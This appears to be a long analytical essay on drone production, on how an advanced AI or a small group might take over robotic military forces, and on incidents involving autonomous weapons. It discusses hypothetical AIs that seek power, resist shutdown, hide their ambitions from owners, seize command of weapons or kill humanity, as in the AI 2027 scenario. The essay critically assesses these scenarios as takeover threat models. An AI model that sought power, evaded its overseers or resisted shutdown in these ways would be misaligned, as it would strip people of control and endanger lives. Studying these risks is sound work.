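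Russia does not publish detailed production data. President Putin put 2024 production at 1.4 million drones, according to The Straits Times' *Russian aircraft production surges as Putin pivots to drone war* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry believes Russia plans to make more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, three million more than in 2025, according to Lenta.ru's *Киев узнал о планах России произвести миллионы FPV-дронов* (2026). That implies about four million in 2025. A Russian deputy prime minister claimed companies could supply over 15,000 a day, as many as they made in a month in 2023, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Companies Can Produce 15,000 FPV Drones Per Day* (2026). That would be about 5.5 million a year.

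TechRadar, however, cites Ukrainian intelligence estimates of only 1.2 to 1.8 million Russian drones a year. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, because Russia wants to look strong and Ukraine wants its allies to pay for more drones. But even 1.2 million in one year is 600 times the number of attack drones that Jane's expected the whole world to buy in ten years.

That comparison is a little unfair, because Jane's was forecasting purchases of military drones before armies bought small FPV drones in bulk. But the forecast was still far too low when compared with longer-range attack drones, which are a closer match. Russia alone builds about 2,000 jet-powered ones a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*.

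China makes most of the world's civilian drones. It exported 4.95 million in 2025, according to the South Korean news report *민간 드론 세계 80%, 中 '저고도 경제' 10년내 시장 규모 70조원* (최, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it exported more than 2.4 million, about 25 percent more than a year earlier, according to customs data cited by the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞 in *大陸無人機稱霸全球市場 上半年出口逾240萬架、年增25%* (2026). These figures suggest that China could make attack drones in enormous numbers if it converted civilian factories, though they don't show how many drones its armed forces buy.

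American production is much smaller. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to buy 340,000 small attack drones by January 2028, with the price falling from $5,000 each to about $2,300, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Maps Major Drone Purchases*. By mid-2026 it had ordered 30,000 and expected to order 60,000 more in September, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*. By then its target price had risen to about $3,000.

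### Which doubts survive

Aguirre assumed that half of the drones in a swarm would each kill someone, so a million deaths would take two million drones. Supply no longer rules out a swarm of that size, since Ukraine received more than two million drones in 2025. But two million would be enough only if the kill rate were that high.

The war in Ukraine provides a rough check on Aguirre's assumption of two drones per death. Ukraine claims to have killed or wounded about 400,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, and its security council attributes about 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. If that share applied to soldiers, three million drones would have caused 240,000 casualties, or about one for every 12 drones. The number of drones per death would be higher, because many of the wounded survived. On the other hand, many drones attacked vehicles, some were still in storage at the end of the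 year, and civilians would probably be easier targets than soldiers, who hide and jam signals. Even so, Aguirre's figure looks too low.

At 12 drones per death, a million deaths would take 12 million drones. Claims about combined Ukrainian and Russian output for 2026 range from six to eight million drones at the lowest to about 16 million at the highest, so 12 million could be more than both countries produce in a year. The table applies both ratios to several prices and keeps Aguirre's doubling to account for delivery.

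| Price of each drone | Cost of a million deaths at 2 drones per death | Cost at 12 drones per death |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (Turchin's camera drone) | $120 million | $720 million |
| $100 (Aguirre's estimate) | $400 million | $2.4 billion |
| $2,300 (Pentagon's original target) | $9.2 billion | $55 billion |
| $5,000 (Pentagon's first orders) | $20 billion | $120 billion |

A large state could afford most of these sums, and many small states could afford the lower ones. Cost is therefore a weak barrier to killing a million people, though a much stronger one to extinction. Even at Aguirre's $400 per death, killing eight billion people would cost $3.2 trillion, and nobody is close to producing Turchin's one-dollar drone.

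Range is a more serious limit. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in January that drones had created a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep along the front, and that the next aim was 100 kilometres (РБК-Україна, *Мільйони дронів за рік*, 2026). Most of the millions of drones in the war in Ukraine could not reach another country's cities, let alone several regions of the world. Longer-range drones are much scarcer. Russia has about 10,000 piston-engine attack drones in stock, UNITED24 Media reported, and one of its largest barrages of the war used only about 600 drones and 90 missiles.

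Annual production also overstates how many drones exist at one time, since armies use them up quickly. If Ukraine makes seven million a year and each spends an average of 30 days between the factory and its last flight, about 575,000 exist on any given day, and hostile software could use only those. A country that stockpiled drones in peacetime might hold many more, even with a smaller industry.

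Most of these drones are also not autonomous weapons. An FPV drone needs a pilot, so hostile software at a headquarters could not launch half a million of them on its own. This limit may weaken quickly, because both sides are adding AI to their drones and the Pentagon wants its 200,000 to be "artificial intelligence-enabled". But that phrase could include drones whose AI only keeps them on a target the pilot has chosen, so it doesn't show how many could fight without a pilot.

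Turchin's condition about defences is harder to judge. The Pentagon had delivered more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, by November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The count doesn't show how many attackers each system could stop. Armies are clearly working on defence, but mainly to protect their own bases and troops. Turchin expected good protection to be available only to small groups for short periods, and billions of civilians have none.

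On the available evidence, his condition about military posture is not met. Ukraine and Russia build FPV drones mainly to stop soldiers and vehicles near the front, and neither is known to be stockpiling swarms to kill whole populations. The lack of such stockpiles would protect people against a government's deliberate plan, but less so against an AI that used an ordinary stockpile for a purpose its owners never intended.

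### Fuel, repair and factories

Armed machines need electricity or fuel, ammunition, spare parts and people to repair them. One-way drones need constant replacement. Each of these needs gives people a chance to stop a hostile force without regaining control of its software.

Suppose hostile software controls 500,000 reusable machines and loses 5 percent of those remaining each day to breakdowns, empty batteries and enemy fire. Without supplies, fewer than half would still work after two weeks, and only about 5,000 after three months. If factories kept delivering 15,000 new machines a day, the force would instead settle at 300,000, where daily losses equal deliveries. Cutting off supplies would therefore do little to prevent a massacre in the first few days, but it could stop a campaign that had to last for months.

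Ukraine's drone industry shows how many people such a campaign would depend on. More than 160 companies make its FPV drones. The analyst told ChinaTalk that nearly all final assembly takes place in Ukraine, but many of the components are imported. Britain's Royal United Services Institute estimates that Chinese firms supply about 80 percent of the world's small and medium-sized civilian drones and their parts, as 최 reported. Ukraine's defence ministry has approved mobile workshops for drone repair. The defence minister said that predictable contracts let manufacturers plan their logistics and order components (UA.News, *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%*, 2026). A hostile AI that took over the drones would have all the same dependencies, including some on countries it did not control.

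However, people could keep supplying a hostile force without knowing it. A factory worker who receives a normal order and salary has no reason to suspect that the customer's software has turned against its owners. If workers did suspect, an AI might pay or threaten them to continue. Supply limits work best when the danger is obvious and suppliers can safely refuse.

Automation would weaken these limits. The Chinese company Autel Robotics already offers patrol drones that return to a base station, recharge and take off again by themselves, according to 蕃新聞. Turchin expected robots to take over more of the work in factories and transport, and thought a large factory that built robots could also help to build new factories. Growth could then become exponential. If an industry that made seven million drones a year doubled its capacity every year, it would make more than seven billion a year after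 a decade.

Besides automatic assembly lines, such an industry would have to mine and refine materials, generate electricity, make computer chips and maintain all the machines involved. If robots handled 99 of 100 essential steps and people handled the other one, people could still stop production. Full automation would remove that control, though the factories and power stations would still be large, fixed targets. Today's drone industry has nothing like this degree of automation. The Straits Times reported that acute labour shortages are among the pressures slowing Russia's wider defence sector. These shortages show how much the sector still depends on workers, and may give it a reason to replace them.

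### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this kind of dependence in a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its three researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They looked at how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not drone swarms. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarised the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

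The researchers thought that even using all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive, because humans are so numerous and spread out. They could not rule out extinction by the other two means, but thought either would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. The nuclear finding supports Turchin's doubts about drones, since a swarm that has to find people one at a time would have even more trouble reaching everyone. It offers no reassurance about a million deaths, because a nuclear war could easily kill far more than that without killing everyone.

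RAND identified four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without people to support it, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

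The last requirement applies directly to drones, because a swarm that destroyed the society around it would also destroy its source of parts and electricity, unless machines could already supply both. The third matters because an AI without automated factories would need human help. A catastrophe that killed a million people would not require all four. It could be over before the attacking force ran short of anything, and an AI could cause it while pursuing some other objective.

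The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that studies threats to humanity's survival, thought RAND had made extinction look too difficult. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argued that an AI already in control could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under false pretences. People would probably never regain control, so the AI could take its time and keep human workers until it had automated their jobs.

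This is a reasonable objection to treating today's supply chains as a permanent defence. But it assumes that the AI already controls society, which is much harder than controlling a stock of drones. Until the AI could do without its workers, it would also have to feed them, keep the power on and make sure enough of them obeyed.

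## How an advanced AI or a small group could take over existing robotic forces

A robotic force is a large stock of armed machines and command software that a state keeps ready for use. It obeys whoever can send it valid orders, so a more capable AI or a handful of people could turn it against its own side if they gained command of it.

### Weapons that only obey

This version of the fear changes several of the five claims and adds a new one, that somebody gains command.

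| Claim | A weapon turns hostile | An AI takes command | A few people take command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The weapon surpasses its designers | The AI surpasses them, and the weapons can be simple | No machine has to surpass anyone |
| Hostility | The weapon acquires a hostile goal | The AI acquires one | The people already have one |
| Command | The weapon needs command only if it uses other machines | The AI has to gain it | The group has to gain it, or already holds it |
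| Failed recall | The weapon ignores or blocks the order | The rightful commanders lose the channel | The plotters hold the channel |
| Force | Needed | Needed | Needed, but a coup takes less |
| No rescue | Needed | Needed | Needed |

An AI could gain command by breaking into the software, by deceiving the people who run it, or by receiving control from a government that wanted faster decisions.

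A small group of people could take over without machines that surpass their designers or turn hostile. They would only need many obedient machines, which takes no scientific breakthrough. Recall could also fail even if every off switch worked. If a president used a robotic force to stay in power illegally, the person entitled to cancel the attack would be the one who ordered it, so the switches might go unused.

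Seizing a capital takes far fewer machines than killing a million people. So a coup would not usually be a global catastrophe in itself, but the regime that followed might cause one.

### From wide-ranging goals to weapons

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that an advanced AI would seek military power even if its makers had built it to do good. Turchin also estimated what it would cost to kill everyone with drones.

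Their argument starts with goals that cover the whole Earth or have no end date. Others will want things that are incompatible with such a goal. The AI's rivals would include its owners, who might switch it off; states, which hold most of the world's power; and teams building other AIs, along with the AIs they built. A naval AI told to keep shipping safe on every ocean forever might treat any foreign navy as a rival, while one told to protect a single port until Friday would have far fewer rivals.

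Rivals then give the AI an instrumental reason to acquire weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger define a weapon as any means of killing an opponent or changing its will without negotiation, which includes hacking as well as bombing. They expect this pressure to affect even an AI that doesn't normally try to maximise anything. It would either lose to more aggressive rivals or behave like them until it had won, much as civilians become soldiers in wartime.

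The argument is strongest if several AIs of similar strength appear at about the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, the first two AIs would arrive about eight hours apart. They admit that most AI teams aren't trying to build general intelligence. With only five serious teams, the average gap would be about two months, and by then the first AI might be too far ahead to challenge. They expect a close contest to be more violent than a lopsided one, because a much stronger AI could disable its opponents with little force.

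An AI that rebels early has to escape and improve itself at the same time. These tasks conflict because escaping favours a small program that watches its surroundings, while self-improvement takes long periods of work on a large one. It also has to fight its creators, who could otherwise have helped when its progress stalled. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that a project whose people and AI both want to dominate the world would outpace one that has to contain its AI. They think a military would most likely own such a project. The AI could still turn on its owners after they had won.

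They illustrate the pressure on governments with a passage from Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character predicts that the superpowers will build strategic computers and keep enlarging them. A parliament that stopped to debate loans for a larger computer would let the enemy get ahead, so parliaments would eventually lose control of the decision without any computer seizing power by force.

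Ordinary AI systems working for many governments and companies might stop an AI that seeks world domination, so Turchin and Denkenberger seem wrong to treat AIs without that ambition as unimportant. They list a similar balance among many AIs as one of their own peaceful alternatives.

### Would its values drift towards fighting?

Turchin and Denkenberger also claim that preparing for war would change the AI's goals. A military AI would be better at violence than at negotiation, so it would come to prefer solving problems by violence. They compare this to arms industries that lobby governments for more military action. The AI might never disarm, because it could always imagine another enemy, even an alien civilisation. They point to the Soviet Union, which put enormous resources into its military instead of the welfare of its workers.

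This claim conflates a change in values with a failure to act on them. The failure to act is the more convincing half, and it requires no change in values. The naval AI's only goal could remain safe shipping, and it could still spend every year building more warships because each year brought another possible threat.

A real change in values is harder to explain. Arms industries lobby because many people's jobs and profits depend on them, and a single AI has no such people inside it. Turchin and Denkenberger say almost any advanced AI would protect its goals from change, so a capable one should try to prevent such a change. They also accept that it might be rational enough to balance military preparation against its original purpose. The comparison with an arms industry would fit better if the AI were made up of thousands of agents competing for computing power, and those assigned to weapons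 gained the most from a war scare.

### Is power useful for almost any goal?

Researchers call the idea behind the second step instrumental convergence: AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that its defenders often run together:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
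2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI might find an army useful without being willing to overthrow a government to get one. Only the third claim supports the fear of takeover, and Thorstad thinks the main arguments for it fail.

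The third claim would be true only of a badly misaligned AI. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. The AI might hardly care whether people lose control, or it might care so much about some other goal that enough progress on it would outweigh the loss. The second depends heavily on whether the goal has limits. Suppose the naval AI values each year of safe shipping at 1 point and a coup against its own government at −1,000. If a coup would secure 50 extra years, attempting one means a net loss of 950 points. If the AI expects a million extra years, the gain far outweighs the penalty. A time limit on the goal could therefore do more to prevent a coup than a larger penalty.

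Thorstad doubts that training would produce such an extreme AI by accident. The usual examples of misaligned goals come from simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Language models understand much more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research, and explained why.

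That conversation is weak evidence, because a model may describe the right choice and still make a different one. The same model, GPT-4o, also gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code. However, neither those answers nor the key-collecting agent's actions come close to a sustained attempt to seize power.

### Counting the possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that gaining power helps achieve most goals. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, they show that a choice that keeps more options open is better under most ways of assigning values to outcomes.

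In a simplified case, a command AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. Nobody knows which outcome it values most. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the one, there is a 90 percent chance that the AI prefers to stay on.

Thorstad objects that an AI that avoids shutdown isn't necessarily trying to take over. It might want to stay on to save whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense. Disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options, since it would leave the AI fewer agents to interact with.

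His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the machine can never leave and where it can do nothing but, say, count sheep. If Dreamland contains 90 states and staying on still leads to nine, the highest number falls in Dreamland in 90 of 99 cases. By the same reasoning as before, most AIs would choose to count sheep. A defender could reply that an intelligent AI would see that all 90 states are much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI would choose, and the original argument for avoiding shutdown fails too.

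Training also doesn't pick values at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he has that preference by luck. There may be many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make him more likely to harm her.

These objections are convincing if the theorem is read as a forecast. The 90 percent figure describes a set of imaginary goals, not the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown, let alone seize an army.

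### The answer from competition

Turchin and Denkenberger's point about competition is probably the best answer to Thorstad, although they made it years before his paper. Most AIs might never seek great power, but those that did could displace the rest. A takeover would also need only one such AI. If one AI system in a thousand sought great power, and governments deployed a thousand independent systems, the chance that at least one of them would seek it would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000).

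An ambitious AI could still fail, because up to 999 others could help stop it. Many systems would be copies of the same model, so they would tend to share faults. A government could therefore have no ambitious systems or hundreds of them.

People decide which systems to keep, so competition doesn't select only for ambition. An army that caught its AI trying to gain power would presumably withdraw it, leaving obedient systems and those that hid their ambitions well. Turchin and Denkenberger's argument also implies that competition favours an AI that cooperates with its owners, at least until they have won, and the owners hold the power while it cooperates.

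### Fewer people who could refuse

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to leave their barracks, officers have to pass on orders, and other units have to stand aside. In August 1991, the coup against Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite units failed to storm the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that robot soldiers could remove this need for cooperation. They also worry that someone could secretly make an AI system loyal to one person or group, so that it appeared to serve the state until the coup began.

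If a plot needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, all 20 will obey only about 12 percent of the time. If automation reduces the number to two, both will obey 81 percent of the time. Real officers watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning, so their decisions aren't independent. That also helps plotters with robots, because a few obedient units could make the coup look successful before anyone had time to object.

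Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point about repression in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by powerful AI, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. Billions is far beyond current production, but a coup would need far fewer. His main fear about such weapons is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'".

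He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He includes democracies because a force that needs few people could bypass the laws and customs that stop an army from turning on its own population. He still wants democracies to have AI-powered weapons, since he sees no other way to resist autocracies. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but his warning also covers his own company and its customers.

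Amodei considers two reasons the danger might be smaller. The first is that nuclear weapons would deter a drone invasion. He replies that powerful AI might find ways to undermine the deterrent, or that an attacker might bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. The second is that defenders could build drones too. He thinks this would work only if they had comparably powerful AI, and even then each government could use its own drones at home. Nuclear deterrence wouldn't prevent that domestic use, because a government can't threaten its own capital with nuclear weapons to stop a coup there.

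### Weapons that can refuse an order

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. Judges or a legal panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the systems to recognise legitimate authority. He also wants to ban domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police.

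Training a weapon to reject unlawful orders conflicts with making it easy to correct. A machine that can judge whether an order is lawful can also misjudge it, and a machine with a hostile goal could disobey by claiming the order was unlawful. Designers could reduce the conflict by letting the machine refuse an order to attack but never an order to stop. This would make it harder to use the force for a massacre, but it would not fully prevent a coup, because plotters could order the units protecting the government to stand down.

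A coup that depends on AI could also give the AI a chance to take over. A commenter on a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI had a hidden goal, the plotters would already have removed the officers and officials most able to stop it. The commenter added that if an AI seized a country and then handed power to the person who had asked for it, that would be evidence that people could still control such systems.

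A human takeover therefore makes an AI takeover more likely, though the two call for different precautions. Designing an AI to always obey the president would protect against the AI rebelling, but not against the president using it to seize power.

### Robotic forces in *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed story of an AI takeover is *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors based it on trends, war games and expert comments. It describes one possible future, with two endings, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that surpasses people while racing against China.

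In the "race" ending, the US government deploys this AI throughout the military because it performs so well in tests. The AI uses the rivalry with China to argue for wider deployment, which is easy because officials already want it. Officials give the AI command through a series of decisions to use a helpful product, so it doesn't need to break into military systems. The country then quickly builds robots, mainly for industry, which let the AI keep an economy running without people. When there are enough robots, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones against survivors.

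The "slowdown" ending also includes a drone takeover, but without bloodshed. Around 2030, China's AI sabotages the government's attempts to suppress protests, and a coup supported by drones leads to elections. The outcome is supposed to be happy, yet it depends on an AI that secretly works against the state that deployed it.

The authors have since changed their forecasts in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff studied the original models, found that three of them moved towards its more cautious view during 2025 and two moved back early in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this they mean AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

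The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated real progress at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years after its start would take about 2.2 to 2.9 years. The update also rated very fast progress after automation as less likely, because the group now accounts for the training needed to put software improvements into effect.

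All these checks concern the speed of AI progress, which doesn't determine whether, or how quickly, generals would give AI command once it arrived. The US military's plan to let AI initiate more actions under human monitoring suggests some movement towards the scenario, but monitored targeting is still far from giving AI control of the armed forces.

The scenario also gives one company a clear lead, which looks less realistic now. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), from the same group, describes a variant in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. That is much closer to the contest in which Turchin and Denkenberger expect AIs to arm against one another. People might also get more help in this variant, since rival companies and their AIs would have reason to expose a plot.

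### Would an AI need armed robots at all?

In *AI 2027*, biological weapons do most of the killing. Amodei notes that an AI could act in the physical world by manipulating or paying people. He also thinks surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment at which anyone would fight back. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Yampolskiy and a colleague, who thought an AI would avoid building an army because everyone would notice. They expected it to seize existing weapons of mass destruction or develop small, sophisticated ones.

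Turchin and Denkenberger largely accept that a very advanced AI might gain control without killing anyone. They worry more about an earlier AI, short of time and facing rivals, which would choose simpler and more brutal methods because they take less planning. Existing armed machines would be most useful to such an AI, because a weaker one couldn't gain command of them and a much stronger one probably wouldn't need them.

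Nobody knows how long AI would stay between those two levels. If the period is short, keeping robotic forces small would do little to prevent a takeover. If it lasts for years, a large stock of obedient weapons could let an AI succeed in a takeover that would otherwise have failed.

The objection is weaker when the plotters are human. They could also use propaganda and surveillance, but they would still need a force to arrest opponents and hold buildings. Robots could do this without relying on soldiers who might refuse.

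Amodei also discusses AI that seeks power for itself, but he finds the simple version of that scenario less worrying than unpredictable behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, praised much of the essay but complained that it did not engage with the actual arguments for expecting an AI takeover. The complaint is fair to the extent that unpredictable behaviour and a planned seizure of power call for different defences. People might notice an erratic command system within days, whereas one planning to take over would have good reason to follow orders until its owners had given it enough machines.

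## What today's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have done

No AI or group of plotters is known to have taken over an army's robotic force. The weapons already in service have done harm, usually because a machine misidentified something or because people trusted it too much. The quality of the evidence on six of the best-known cases varies widely.

| Case | What the machine decided | What people decided | Who was harmed | How sure the facts are |
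|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missiles, Iraq war, 2003 | That two friendly jets were missiles | To trust the system, and to ready the launchers | Three allied aircrew killed | Main events well established, exact causes less so |
| Anti-aircraft gun, South Africa, 2007 | Probably nothing | To hold a live-fire exercise | Nine soldiers killed | Deaths certain, software fault unlikely |
| Kargu-2 drone, Libya, 2020 | Possibly which targets to attack | To launch it at retreating troops | Nobody confirmed | Poor |
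| Ten drones, Ukraine, 2024 | Which targets to attack | Which area to search | Reportedly at least two Russian soldiers | One developer's account |
| Molniya drone, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | What to hit at a petrol station | To attack that station | Three civilians killed | Deaths certain, autonomy probable |
| Maven targeting software, Iran, 2026 | How to rank targets, and perhaps which to list | To approve each strike | More than 150 people killed at one school | Deaths certain, the AI's share disputed |

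### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the attack, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets.

In March 2003 an air-defence battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft "performed very poorly" during the war, according to a summary report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005).

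The other shooting, in April, shows how a person can approve an attack by accident. Hawley (2017), who studied both incidents as an Army psychologist, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He did not know, or had forgotten, that a battery in automatic mode would then fire by itself. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile but hit a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot.

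An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned the Army about such accidents in a 1992 paper, and one of the investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

### Two weaker precedents

In October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise in South Africa and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. The gun could aim and fire under computer control, so early news reports speculated about a software fault. The military's inquiry instead blamed a broken pin in the gear that turned the gun. If the inquiry was right, the case has almost nothing to do with autonomy, although it still appears in lists of robot killings.

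The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used Kargu-2s and other drones a year earlier against retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel described them as programmed to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". It did not make clear whether any Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode, and it did not identify anyone killed by one. Many news reports nevertheless took the panel's description to mean that a drone had hunted people by itself for the first time. The manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack.

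### Drones without an operator's link in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger but still incomplete. In June 2026 the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a trial two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in which ten drones cut their communications, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He said his company had not repeated the trial.

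The claim comes from Kokhanovskyy alone, and the government in Kyiv has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial reason to show that his drones work. The drones sent back no video, so the figure of at least two dead must rest on some other observation, such as a second drone watching. His account is unproven but plausible, since the necessary technology existed in 2024.

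On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had flown without an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The attack involved about six drones, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that sell for a few hundred dollars, and investigators found terrain images and code for recognising certain targets on one of them. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that a preliminary Ukrainian assessment named a specialised Russian drone brigade as the main operator of the AI version.

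This is good evidence that Russia was using such drones in the city. The evidence that one of them killed the three civilians is slightly weaker, because the wreckage officials showed reporters came from two other drones that had failed to explode.

People chose the petrol station, and the software was reportedly looking for propane tanks there. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside it before reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Most reports call the drone fully autonomous, but it may not be under the American definition. If the tanks at that one station count as a "specific target group" that an operator selected, the drone was semi-autonomous, like a torpedo that homes in on a chosen ship. It was clearly autonomous if it could have flown on to tanks elsewhere.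 Either way, the human decision to attack a petrol station in a city put civilians in the most danger.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Its planners relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then ranks targets and suggests which unit and weapon to use against each. Anthropic's Claude model helped rank the targets. US policy still required people to select every target (Defense One, 2026).

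On the first day, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children; some counts put the total at 175. A Tomahawk of this kind flies to the coordinates it receives, so the missiles did not select the school as a target. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a wall had separated them since sometime between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

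Accounts of the AI's role in the strike differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials who said the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. They thought AI might even have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Klare, however, describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

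Pentagon investigators later found that reliance on AI, faulty intelligence and old images had contributed to the school strike in Iran. Some staff expected Maven, Palantir's software, to flag outdated information, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

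These accounts can be reconciled. People supplied the wrong information, and other people assumed that the software would catch the mistake. No published evidence suggests that Maven misidentified an image of a school as a naval base. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. That finding concerns the United States' conduct and does not depend on which program its planners used.

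### Misidentification, changed conditions and deception

The Patriot failures came partly from using the system in a different kind of war from the one it was designed for. Hawley traced the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be no friendly aircraft to hit. Over Iraq, allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while the Patriots had to counter only nine enemy missiles.

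The batteries made two mistakes in 41,000 flights, a low error rate of about one in 20,000. But they had so few real missiles to shoot at that those mistakes made up 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. If they had made two mistakes while facing 1,000 missiles, only 0.2 percent of their engagements would have been wrong. The share of a weapon's engagements that are mistakes can therefore rise sharply with no change in its software, because the enemy fires less often.

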